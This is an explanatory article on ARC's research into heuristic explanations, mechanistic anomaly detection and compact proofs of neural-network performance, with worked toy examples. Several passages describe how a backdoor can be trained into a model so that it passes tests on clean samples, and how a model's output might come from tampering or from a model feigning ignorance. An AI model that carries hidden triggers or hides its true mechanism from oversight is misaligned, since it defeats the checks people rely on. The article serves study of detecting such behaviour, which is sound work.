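# Heuristic Explanations and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection in Neural Networks

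## What it means to explain a network's behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers set by training, and its developers can end up with a network that works well without knowing why. A *heuristic explanation* is a formal account of why a network behaves as it does on average over its inputs. An algorithm can use the explanation to estimate that behaviour, and the explanation can be revised when someone points out structure in the network that it missed. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the task of telling whether the network's output on a particular input arises for the usual reason or a different one. Both ideas, in this form, come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations to build anomaly detectors.

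### Weights, activations and inputs

A network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by factors called *weights*, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The neuron's output is its *activation*, which changes from one network input to the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A modern AI has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

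Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what the signals in a network do together. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, says that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals from an artificial network within minutes.

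An *input distribution* is a collection of possible inputs and how often each one occurs. Examples are the questions people type into a chatbot and all strings of 30 bits, each equally likely. The same network can do well on one distribution and badly on another, so a claim about its behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats a network's behaviour as a single number f(x) for each input x, obtained by running the model on x and measuring some property of the output. For example, if f(x) is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, the average of f over the input distribution is the model's accuracy. Most of what follows concerns averages of this kind.

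### Averages, and how two quantities move together

A toy network shows the vocabulary at work. It takes two bits, a and b, and all four combinations are equally likely. One neuron has the activation X = 2a. The other has the activation Y = 2a + 2b. The output f is X times Y. (Real networks mostly combine activations in other ways, but a product keeps the arithmetic short.)

| a | b | X | Y | f |
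|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The *expectation* of a quantity, written E[X], is its average over the input distribution. Here E[X] = 1, E[Y] = 2 and E[f] = 3. The *variance* measures spread, and is the average squared difference between a quantity and its expectation. X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and f has variance 11. The *covariance* of X and Y is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]) over the four rows, which is 1. It is positive when X tends to be high where Y is high, and negative when X tends to be high where Y is low.

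The average of a product exactly equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. In the toy network, the average of the product is 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, whereas leaving out the covariance would give 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses this rule when estimating a computation's output step by step.

The same answer can be calculated from the weights, without the table. A fair bit has average 1/2 and variance 1/4, so X averages 1 and Y averages 2. The two neurons share only the bit a, each with weight 2, so their covariance is 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1, and f averages 3. This calculation also shows that the average is 3 rather than 2 because both neurons depend on a.

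### The average, the reason and the single input

Three questions about a trained network are easy to confuse: how it behaves on average, why it behaves that way, and whether the same reason explains its behaviour on a particular input.

The usual way to study a network is *sampling*, which means drawing inputs at random from the distribution, running the network on them and averaging the results. Christiano and his co-authors describe machine learning practice as a whole in these terms. Developers choose weights that do well on training examples, then judge safety by the model's behaviour on held-out examples. Sampling takes little computation and requires no understanding of the weights, and it usually works for the question about averages. The average of 100 random runs of the toy network will typically miss the true value by about 0.33, the square root of 11/100. With 10,000 runs, the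 typical error falls to about 0.033.

Sampling can miss rare events, even when it is used only to estimate an average. If the toy network is widened so that Y takes in 29 bits besides a, each with weight 2, then X still averages 1, Y now averages 30, the covariance is still 1, and f averages 31. Suppose someone then adds a unit that stays at zero on every input except one particular string of 30 bits, where it adds ten billion to the output. There are about 1.07 billion such strings, so the true average rises from 31 to roughly 40. Ten thousand random runs have about one chance in 100,000 of including that string, so the sample average will almost certainly be near 31, with no sign of a problem. A person who found the extra unit among the weights could calculate its contribution (ten billion divided by 1.07 billion, or about 9.3) without ever running the network on that string. In a real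 network, the difficulty would be finding the unit.

The extra unit is a crude *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that only particular inputs trigger. ARC describes how an attacker could make one by training a model to do an ordinary task on clean data while also training it to give large outputs on a second, backdoor set of inputs, with little effect on the clean task. The model then performs normally in tests on clean samples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers draws the lesson that we should never assume a model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are) is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

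A sample average doesn't explain why a network behaves as it does. A network that output 3 on every input would have the same average as the first toy network but work in a completely different way. In a less artificial example from ARC, two models might make the same predictions about video in which objects stay where they were put, but through completely different computations. One represents objects as basic items with stable properties, while the other simulates atoms and light, and the stability of objects follows from the physics.

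"Why" is also ambiguous. One answer is that the model predicts stable objects because training pushed it to match the world, where objects are stable. ARC calls this the teleological explanation. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of how these weights produce this pattern of outputs on this distribution of inputs. Such an explanation can leave out training history, because once the weights are fixed, how they came about does not affect what the network computes.

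Knowing the usual mechanism behind a behaviour does not establish what produced a particular instance of it. One of ARC's examples is a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. A language model could write the same line because it lacks the right answer or because it has the answer but is writing a character who would not know it. Similarly, in ARC's best-known illustration, a camera feed showing a diamond safe in its vault could come from a safe diamond or from tampered cameras. More samples will improve an estimate of how often such outputs occur, but they cannot show which mechanism produced a particular one. ARC's plan requires the explanation first, because a test for departures from the usual mechanism has to compare against that mechanism.

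### Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

Most attempts to explain networks aim for something a person can read. The field, called mechanistic interpretability, typically produces statements such as "this neuron responds to pointed objects". That example comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which describes work by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire. The neuron had puzzled researchers because it responded both to the faces of foxes and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

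If that figure holds up, it is a large advance in reading neurons one at a time. In the same article, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something harmful when it fires with others. The toy network has a small version of this problem. "X doubles a" and "Y doubles a and b and adds them" are correct readings of the two neurons, but someone who relied only on them and multiplied the neurons' averages would still get the average output wrong by the covariance.

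ARC set out to explain networks without requiring that a person understand the explanation. Christiano and his co-authors sort methods by whether their results are for people to understand or for machines to check, and by whether their conclusions are final. Machines can check a formal proof, and its conclusion is final, while interpretability gives people results to understand, but its conclusions are uncertain. Christiano and his co-authors propose formal heuristic arguments, which machines could check but whose conclusions would be uncertain. They look beyond interpretability because it is not clear that every model works in a way people could understand, or what "understanding" a model means.

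There is still only a sketch of what such an explanation would look like for a full-sized model. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes starting from a generic explanation with many adjustable numbers and tuning them by gradient descent, the method used to train the networks. ARC expects that this would have to happen alongside the model's own training. The procedure doesn't limit the explanation to a readable size, and it could plausibly grow as large as the network. Another algorithm would use the explanation, and might estimate how often the model fails or check a new input against the usual mechanism. If people can't judge an explanation by reading it, they need another way to test its quality, and ARC's candidate is a score in bits called surprise accounting.

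An explanation of a network's behaviour can be as large as the network itself, because it only has to be shorter than a list of every case. For the widened toy network, with its 30 bits of input, that list would have more than a billion rows. The calculation that gave its average of 31 took one line, and would still take one line with 300 bits. In ARC's own small example, a logic circuit with eight inputs, the full list has 256 cases and the explanation is 23 bits long.

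The gap is far wider for language models. A prompt of 100 word-pieces, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^470 forms. An explanation with one term for each of a trillion (10^12) weights would be too long for a person to read, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the length of a list with one entry for each possible prompt.

### From 2022 to 2026

In its first technical report, in December 2021, ARC posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is how to get a model to reveal what it has worked out internally when its outputs might mislead. The two central ideas followed in November 2022. The paper on the presumption of independence was posted to the forum LessWrong on 20 November, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, and Christiano posted the essay on mechanistic anomaly detection on 25 November. About a third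 of ARC's research at the time went into making heuristic arguments precise, and another third into using them to detect anomalies.

In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting. It released the proposal together with a paper by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others on short formal proofs about a small network. ARC had supported that work and concluded from it that strict proof would not scale. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi, who had by then left ARC, published a series of posts on the obstacles in ARC's agenda, with one post each on finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare events.

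ARC's emphasis changed during 2025. Its new aim, described in Eric Neyman's progress update "Competing with sampling" (18 November 2025), was to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. This is much easier to check than "explain the network", because anyone can run both methods and compare the errors. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve ARC's estimates for networks with random weights.

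The 2026 overview of the agenda describes anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models achieve low loss. Christiano spent part of the intervening years in government, as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as its executive director in the summer of 2026, with the search for mechanistic explanations as his main task.

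## Short proofs as explanations

If researchers understand how a network works, proving that it performs well should take them less effort than checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure explanations. They use an explanation to write a *compact proof*, a formal proof of a bound on the network's performance that is much shorter than a check of every input. They then judge the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the bound is to the network's true performance.

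The statement to prove has the form "this network's accuracy on this input distribution is at least b". The proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The argument is short even compared with the list of weights, so the proof's length is defined as the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Its tightness is b divided by the true accuracy.

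Two proofs require no understanding of the network. In the trivial proof, the program returns a bound of zero for every network. This bound is valid and takes almost no computation, but it is useless. Researchers call a bound at or near zero *vacuous*. In the brute-force proof, the program runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that takes much less computation than brute force and gives a bound well above zero.

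### A network that outputs the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiment K is 4, the largest value for which the brute-force proof was feasible. This gives 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, all equally likely. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, known as seeds. Each network has only about 8,300 weights and was trained on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

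Each network has one *attention head*, a component that divides a total weight of 1 among the four positions and adds up their contributions in proportion to those weights. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Taking one network apart showed that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that the head raises the score of whatever number it attends to. For example, if the input is 12, 60, 35, 58, the 60 gets about 92% of the attention and the 58 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 60.

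Everything else in the network has little effect. A *direct path* carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head, and each position adds a small contribution. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. Summary statistics for the other networks fit the same description.

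### How the cubic proof saves work

The brute-force proof takes an estimated 2^47 operations, or about 140 trillion. The *cubic proof* takes about 2^25, or 34 million, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. It is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here). For brute force, the number of operations grows with the fifth power when K is 4.

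The program first groups inputs by their largest number, their last number and how many of the other positions hold fillers, meaning numbers smaller than the largest. In one group, for example, the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two of the other three positions hold fillers. There are three ways to place the fillers and 50 possible values for each, so this group has 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 inputs.

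Most of the saving comes from a theorem about mixed fillers. Suppose the two fillers are 10 and 30, and consider the difference between a wrong answer's score and the right answer's. Gross and colleagues prove that the part of this difference due to the attention head's copying always lies between its value with two 10s and its value with two 30s. If the program proves that the network answers correctly in both cases, the network must also answer correctly with one of each. The program therefore has to try only 50 filler values, rather than 2,500 pairs.

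The order of the numbers still matters a little, because some positions get slightly more attention than others. Another theorem shows that the worst order puts equal numbers next to each other when the positions are ranked by attention. The fillers therefore occupy either the positions with the most attention or those with the least, and the program needs to try only these two orders. Each position also makes a small contribution to the scores, for which the program uses the worst value from any position.

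The program now checks each filler value to see whether any wrong answer could beat 50. If n of the 50 values pass, it certifies 3 × n × n inputs as correct. Repeating this for every group takes about 179,000 checks, instead of 16.8 million runs of the network. Each check also takes little compute, because the program multiplies the network's matrices together once and reuses the results.

This procedure takes several shortcuts that keep the bound valid but lower it. If two of the 50 filler values fail, the program certifies 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 inputs and leaves the other 588 uncertified. The network may well answer many of those correctly, since a filler that fails often appears beside one that passes. The program also adds up worst cases that could never occur together. It assumes the most harmful position contribution even if that position gets almost no attention, and it picks the worst-case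 wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each number in the input, so that answer may be 49 in one part of the sum and 12 in another.

On average, then, the networks answer 4.6% of all inputs correctly without the proof being able to confirm it. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would give a much closer estimate, typically within 0.03 percentage points of the true accuracy. Unlike the sample, the proof guarantees that accuracy on all inputs is no lower than its bound. A backdoor could still lie among the roughly 790,000 inputs that the proof leaves uncertified.

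### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

The 102 proof strategies are brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants that need even less computation. These variants don't check every combination of three numbers. They treat all fillers well below the largest number as a single worst case, and they count an input as wrong if a filler comes too close to the largest number.

The proofs also bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose one part adds 10y to a score and another subtracts 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which only show that the total is at least −10. The "mean+diff trick" reduces this loss by averaging one part over everything except y and adding this average to the other part before taking minimums. In this example, it recovers the exact answer of 0. In the real proofs,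 it raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Approximating attention in these networks can also shorten a proof. A table of 64 × 64 entries records how much attention each number gives to each other number, and nearly all of it follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more. The strength of this pattern (its singular value, in linear algebra) is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. A program can calculate with the main pattern alone and bound the error from leaving out the rest.

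| Proof (K = 4) | Estimated operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Main attention pattern, careful error bound | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Main attention pattern, simple error bound | 2^22 | 28.4% | 2^12 |

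The advantage over brute force grows quickly with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues reused their strategies on networks trained with K equal to 5, 10 and 20. At K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. The proof's average bound falls as K grows, from 95.3% at K = 4 to 94.1% at 5, 91.4% at 10 and 88.4% at 20, although the true accuracy estimated by sampling is 99.5% even at 20.

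All of these proofs have a small formal gap. They treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, and bounding the difference is left to later work.

### What length and tightness measure

The paper reports that shorter proofs both required and provided more mechanistic understanding. It measures this understanding by counting *unexplained dimensions*, the values that a proof still has to look up one by one because the explanation does not predict them. The brute-force proof has about a billion, one for each of the 64 scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof has about 16,000, and the proofs that use the main attention pattern have about 4,000.

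This relationship is partly built in, since the authors used their understanding to shorten the proofs. Their failures are more informative. They could not find a way to bound the copying step with little computation, and this was also the part they understood least. The proofs also taught them something about the model. Replacing the direct path's effect with its average hardly changed the bound, which implies that this effect depends little on the last number. This is a modest discovery, and the authors say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

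They also found that more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds. They tested this by applying the same kind of proof, and so the same length, to many networks. The bounds tend to be tighter for networks that follow the main attention pattern more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bounds when K is 4, and for between 22% and 42% in the other settings. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

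When all the strategies are pooled, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the most compressed, and compression loses detail. Comparing two explanations by their bounds alone is therefore misleading. One is clearly better if it gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge work in mechanistic interpretability, recommends compact proofs because they can score accuracy and simplicity together for a mechanistic explanation found by any method.

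### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to making the proofs even shorter was bounding how approximation errors combine. The attention table is the product of several smaller matrices. If a program computes the whole table and then keeps only the main pattern, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix first, without ever computing the whole table, would take less computation, but it introduces a small error in each matrix, and multiplying the matrices combines these errors. Without knowing how they combine, the proof must assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

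Gross and colleagues use the term *structureless noise* for small differences between the explanation and the real network that have no known pattern. A simple example shows why these differences are such a problem for short proofs. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, the size of their total is typically around 10 but could be 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule that out, which may require examining the errors one by one, the work that the proof was meant to avoid.

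Better interpretability may not solve this. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to build up from layer to layer. If so, an explanation could capture all the structure in a network and still not lead to a useful proof. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, and researchers have also made a heuristic estimate for the same max-of-K model. Whether proofs can scale is disputed. Gross and colleagues treat it as an open question that depends largely on whether interpretability scales, whereas ARC values the work mainly as a starting point for alternatives.

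### Networks trained on group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies compact proofs to networks that earlier researchers had disagreed about. The networks learn to combine the elements of a *group*, which in the main experiment is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given one of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

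In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that such networks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and applying a rearrangement only shuffles the vectors in that set. In the main example, the set consists of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

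Their program takes in the explanation along with the weights, and uses it to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run gives its *margin*, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, and certifies every pair for which the margin exceeds that amount. A false explanation cannot push the bound above the true accuracy, and it lowers the bound because the idealised network it produces is unlike the real one.

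Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof's average bound was 50.4%, but the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the networks where the proof failed did not fit the explanation: either a vector that should have been constant varied, or some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

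The failed proofs were useful because Wu and colleagues learned from them that they understood only about half of their 100 networks. The patterns that the two earlier teams had reported were present in all 100, so they could not be used to tell the two halves apart. Researchers more often test an explanation with a *causal intervention*, in which they alter part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before.

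A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. This does not refute the explanation, which makes correct observations about individual neurons. Researchers have to turn an informal explanation into a proof by hand, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one could result from a flaw in either the explanation or the proof.

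### Proofs without hand-written arguments

In both studies, people had to examine a particular kind of network and write a proof for it. Work published in 2026 tries to automate parts of this process. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verification software to search vision networks for *circuits*, the components responsible for a particular behaviour. The software can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee differs from a compact proof's because a circuit can agree with a network that gives the wrong answer.

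*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) stays closer to the original aim of bounding performance. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations in many layers of the original network from a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper sets out a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which would in principle remove the need to write a new argument for each network.

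The proof works through the network one layer at a time, bounding how far the crosscoder's reconstruction could be from the true activations. At each layer, the error is at most the previous layer's bound times the most that the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer introduces. If every layer could double a difference, the bound on an error in the first layer would grow about 1,000-fold over the next ten layers, even if errors never grew that much in practice.

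Part of the new error arises because features interact. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, when several features usually contribute. In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature in ordinary crosscoders supplied an average of 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63% of the performance of a crosscoder trained with the penalty, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

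With these gains, the bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons, but they are still vacuous for the whole model, so they do not yet give a useful proof. The paper therefore presents its measure of interaction as the main result, and reports early signs that it could help detect anomalies in models with backdoors.

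## Heuristic explanations: estimates open to revision

A proof has to allow for every coincidence it cannot rule out, so small patternless errors ruin short proofs. A heuristic explanation starts from a best guess about how the parts of a computation combine, and the guess changes when someone points out structure it missed.

Suppose a circuit computes X AND NOT X, where X is a fair bit. X and NOT X each equal 1 with probability 1/2. Someone who knew only these two probabilities would do best to multiply them and estimate that the output is 1 with probability 1/4. This default is called the *presumption of independence*, which estimates the average of a product as the product of the averages until someone points out a correlation. Here the two signals are correlated because they are never both 1. Their covariance is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, and adding this to the first estimate gives the correct answer,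 0.

The same thing happens in a small network whose input x follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. Each neuron has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the output averages 0.798. Assuming the neurons are independent gives an estimate of 0.682 for its variance. But one neuron is always zero when the other is active, so their covariance is −0.159. The variance of a sum includes the covariance twice, which lowers the estimate to the true value, 0.363.

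An error in the variance matters as soon as another layer uses the output. If the next unit squares the output, the independence estimate of that unit's average is 1.318, while the true average is 1.

### From prime numbers to an algorithm

Mathematicians already reason this way about questions they cannot settle by proof. Christiano and colleagues start with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near 10,000 has about a one in nine chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about 1% of numbers in that region would start a twin pair, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same estimate, extended to ever larger numbers, predicts infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

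This estimate can be wrong by chance, since the interval might happen to contain no pairs, or three. It can also be wrong because the two events are related in a way it ignores. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance but not for structure that everyone has overlooked. Here the events are slightly related, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, which is wrong because one of the two numbers must be even.

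Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, illustrates how new considerations change a heuristic estimate. For n = 4, treating the relevant events as independent gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking the case a = 6 lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the fact that any solution can be scaled up into others lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections, for how fourth powers are spread out and for their remainders when divided by 5, raise it to 2.2%. For n = 3, the first estimate is badly wrong. It predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million and near certainty that at least one exists somewhere. There are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, and there are no small ones.

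The method can also be more accurate than expert opinion. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The independence estimate predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

In all these arguments, the presumption of independence is the only step that is not ordinary deduction. Christiano and colleagues want a program that can carry out such reasoning, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, which it does not have to find itself, and returns an estimate of the quantity. They model it on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Unlike a verifier, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. It takes a set of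 arguments because one valid proof settles a question, but two heuristic arguments can shift the estimate in opposite directions, and the estimator has to combine them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty numbers √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument proving that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second argument proving that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

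Learning the first two digits does not change the estimate of the other eighteen. Sampling, by contrast, assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. If a thousand randomly chosen terms of an enormous sum all equal 7, sampling gives an estimate of about 7 for the average term. The kind of estimator that ARC most wants, which it calls deductive, corrects its estimates of only those thousand terms until it has an argument for why the rest should also be 7. This looks like a worse way to predict the sum, and ARC accepts that sampling is often more convincing, but ARC wants to understand why the sum has the value it does. Sampling would give the same answer even if someone had scrambled the program beyond recognition, so its answer cannot depend on having found the program's structure.

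### Passing averages and correlations through a network

The simplest estimators estimate each unit of a computation in order, using the ones before it. *Mean propagation* keeps only an average for each unit and treats all units as independent. Christiano and colleagues try the equivalent method on a small logic circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is 1. The method gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being 1 and the output a 47% chance. The true chance for the output is only 25%, because the gates share an input and usually have the same value.

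*Covariance propagation* also keeps a variance for each unit and a covariance for each pair. The earlier calculation for the toy network that multiplies X = 2a by Y = 2a + 2b used this method and gave the exact average, 3. The variance of a product depends on more than averages and covariances, so the algorithm assumes that the units follow a joint normal distribution, the version of the bell curve for several variables. For the toy network, this gives a variance of 13. The true value is 11, and assuming full independence would give 8.

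A thousand units have about half a million pairs, and a large model has far too many to track. The algorithm can save work by tracking only some pairs and setting every other covariance to zero. A heuristic argument is then a list of pairs to track. For X AND NOT X, the list needs only the pair made up of X and NOT X. Combining two arguments means merging their lists.

Covariance propagation can miss relationships among three or more variables that do not show up in any pair. Let a and b be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let c be their product. No two of the three are correlated, so covariance propagation estimates the average of a × b × c as 0, although it is always 1. *Cumulants* extend covariance to larger groups. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the covariance. The third is the average of a three-way product minus the part that averages and covariances account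 for. In this example, the third cumulant is 1. *Cumulant propagation* passes these quantities from unit to unit, up to a chosen group size or for a chosen list of groups, and sets all the others to zero. The 2022 paper says that tracking larger groups kept improving the estimates but took more computation, though it does not report the experiments. ARC has since measured the method's accuracy on networks with random weights.

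A related approach fits a normal distribution to each layer's activations in turn. It computes their means and covariances, then feeds the normal distribution with those values into the next layer in place of the true distribution. In the ReLU network, the true output is the absolute value of x, which is never negative. The fitted normal distribution has the right mean and variance, but about 9% of it lies below zero. Adding another ReLU at the end would therefore raise the estimated mean from 0.798 to 0.824, even though the network's true output would stay the same.

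Replacing the true distribution can also discard a fact that determines the output. Suppose the first layer passes on its input x together with h(x), where h is a scrambling function whose output looks like a random bit. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, so the output is always 1. A normal distribution fitted between the layers cannot represent the fact that the second number is h of the first, so the estimate is 1/2. A single model of all the layers together could keep this fact, but it is much less clear how to build one. Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a heuristic argument about a network could be such a model, describing how the network's internal activations are distributed.

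### What an estimator should satisfy

These algorithms all return numbers, but it is not obvious what would make an algorithm correct. An estimator is allowed to be wrong, so it can't be held to the standard for a proof verifier, which must never accept a proof of a false statement. Christiano and colleagues instead ask that an estimator be coherent, and list six coherence properties.

| Property | Requirement |
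|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged. |
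| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since they rely on an intuitive sense of what counts as relevant or related.

Linearity alone rules out some natural ideas, such as estimating a quantity as the midpoint of the best proved bounds on it. Let A and B be bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. Exactly one of four cases holds: both are 1, only A is, only B is, or neither is. By linearity, the estimates for the four cases should add up to 1. But all anyone can prove about each case is that its value lies between 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimate is 1/2 for each, for a total of 2.

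Cumulant propagation has all the properties except respect for proofs. It can return a negative estimate for the average of a square, which cannot be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the algorithm tracks the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, both 0.9. It does not track the covariance of X with Z, so it sets that to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. Since X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, a better default for their covariance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

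This repair is feasible for covariances because the algorithm can track every pair if necessary. The same failure occurs with higher cumulants, where the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would remove the absurd answers, but it would discard the information behind them and, in its simple form, break linearity. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two years later, ARC's follow-up paper still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

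### Arguments chosen to mislead

The list does not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because that would be too much to ask. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing more is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the correct proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

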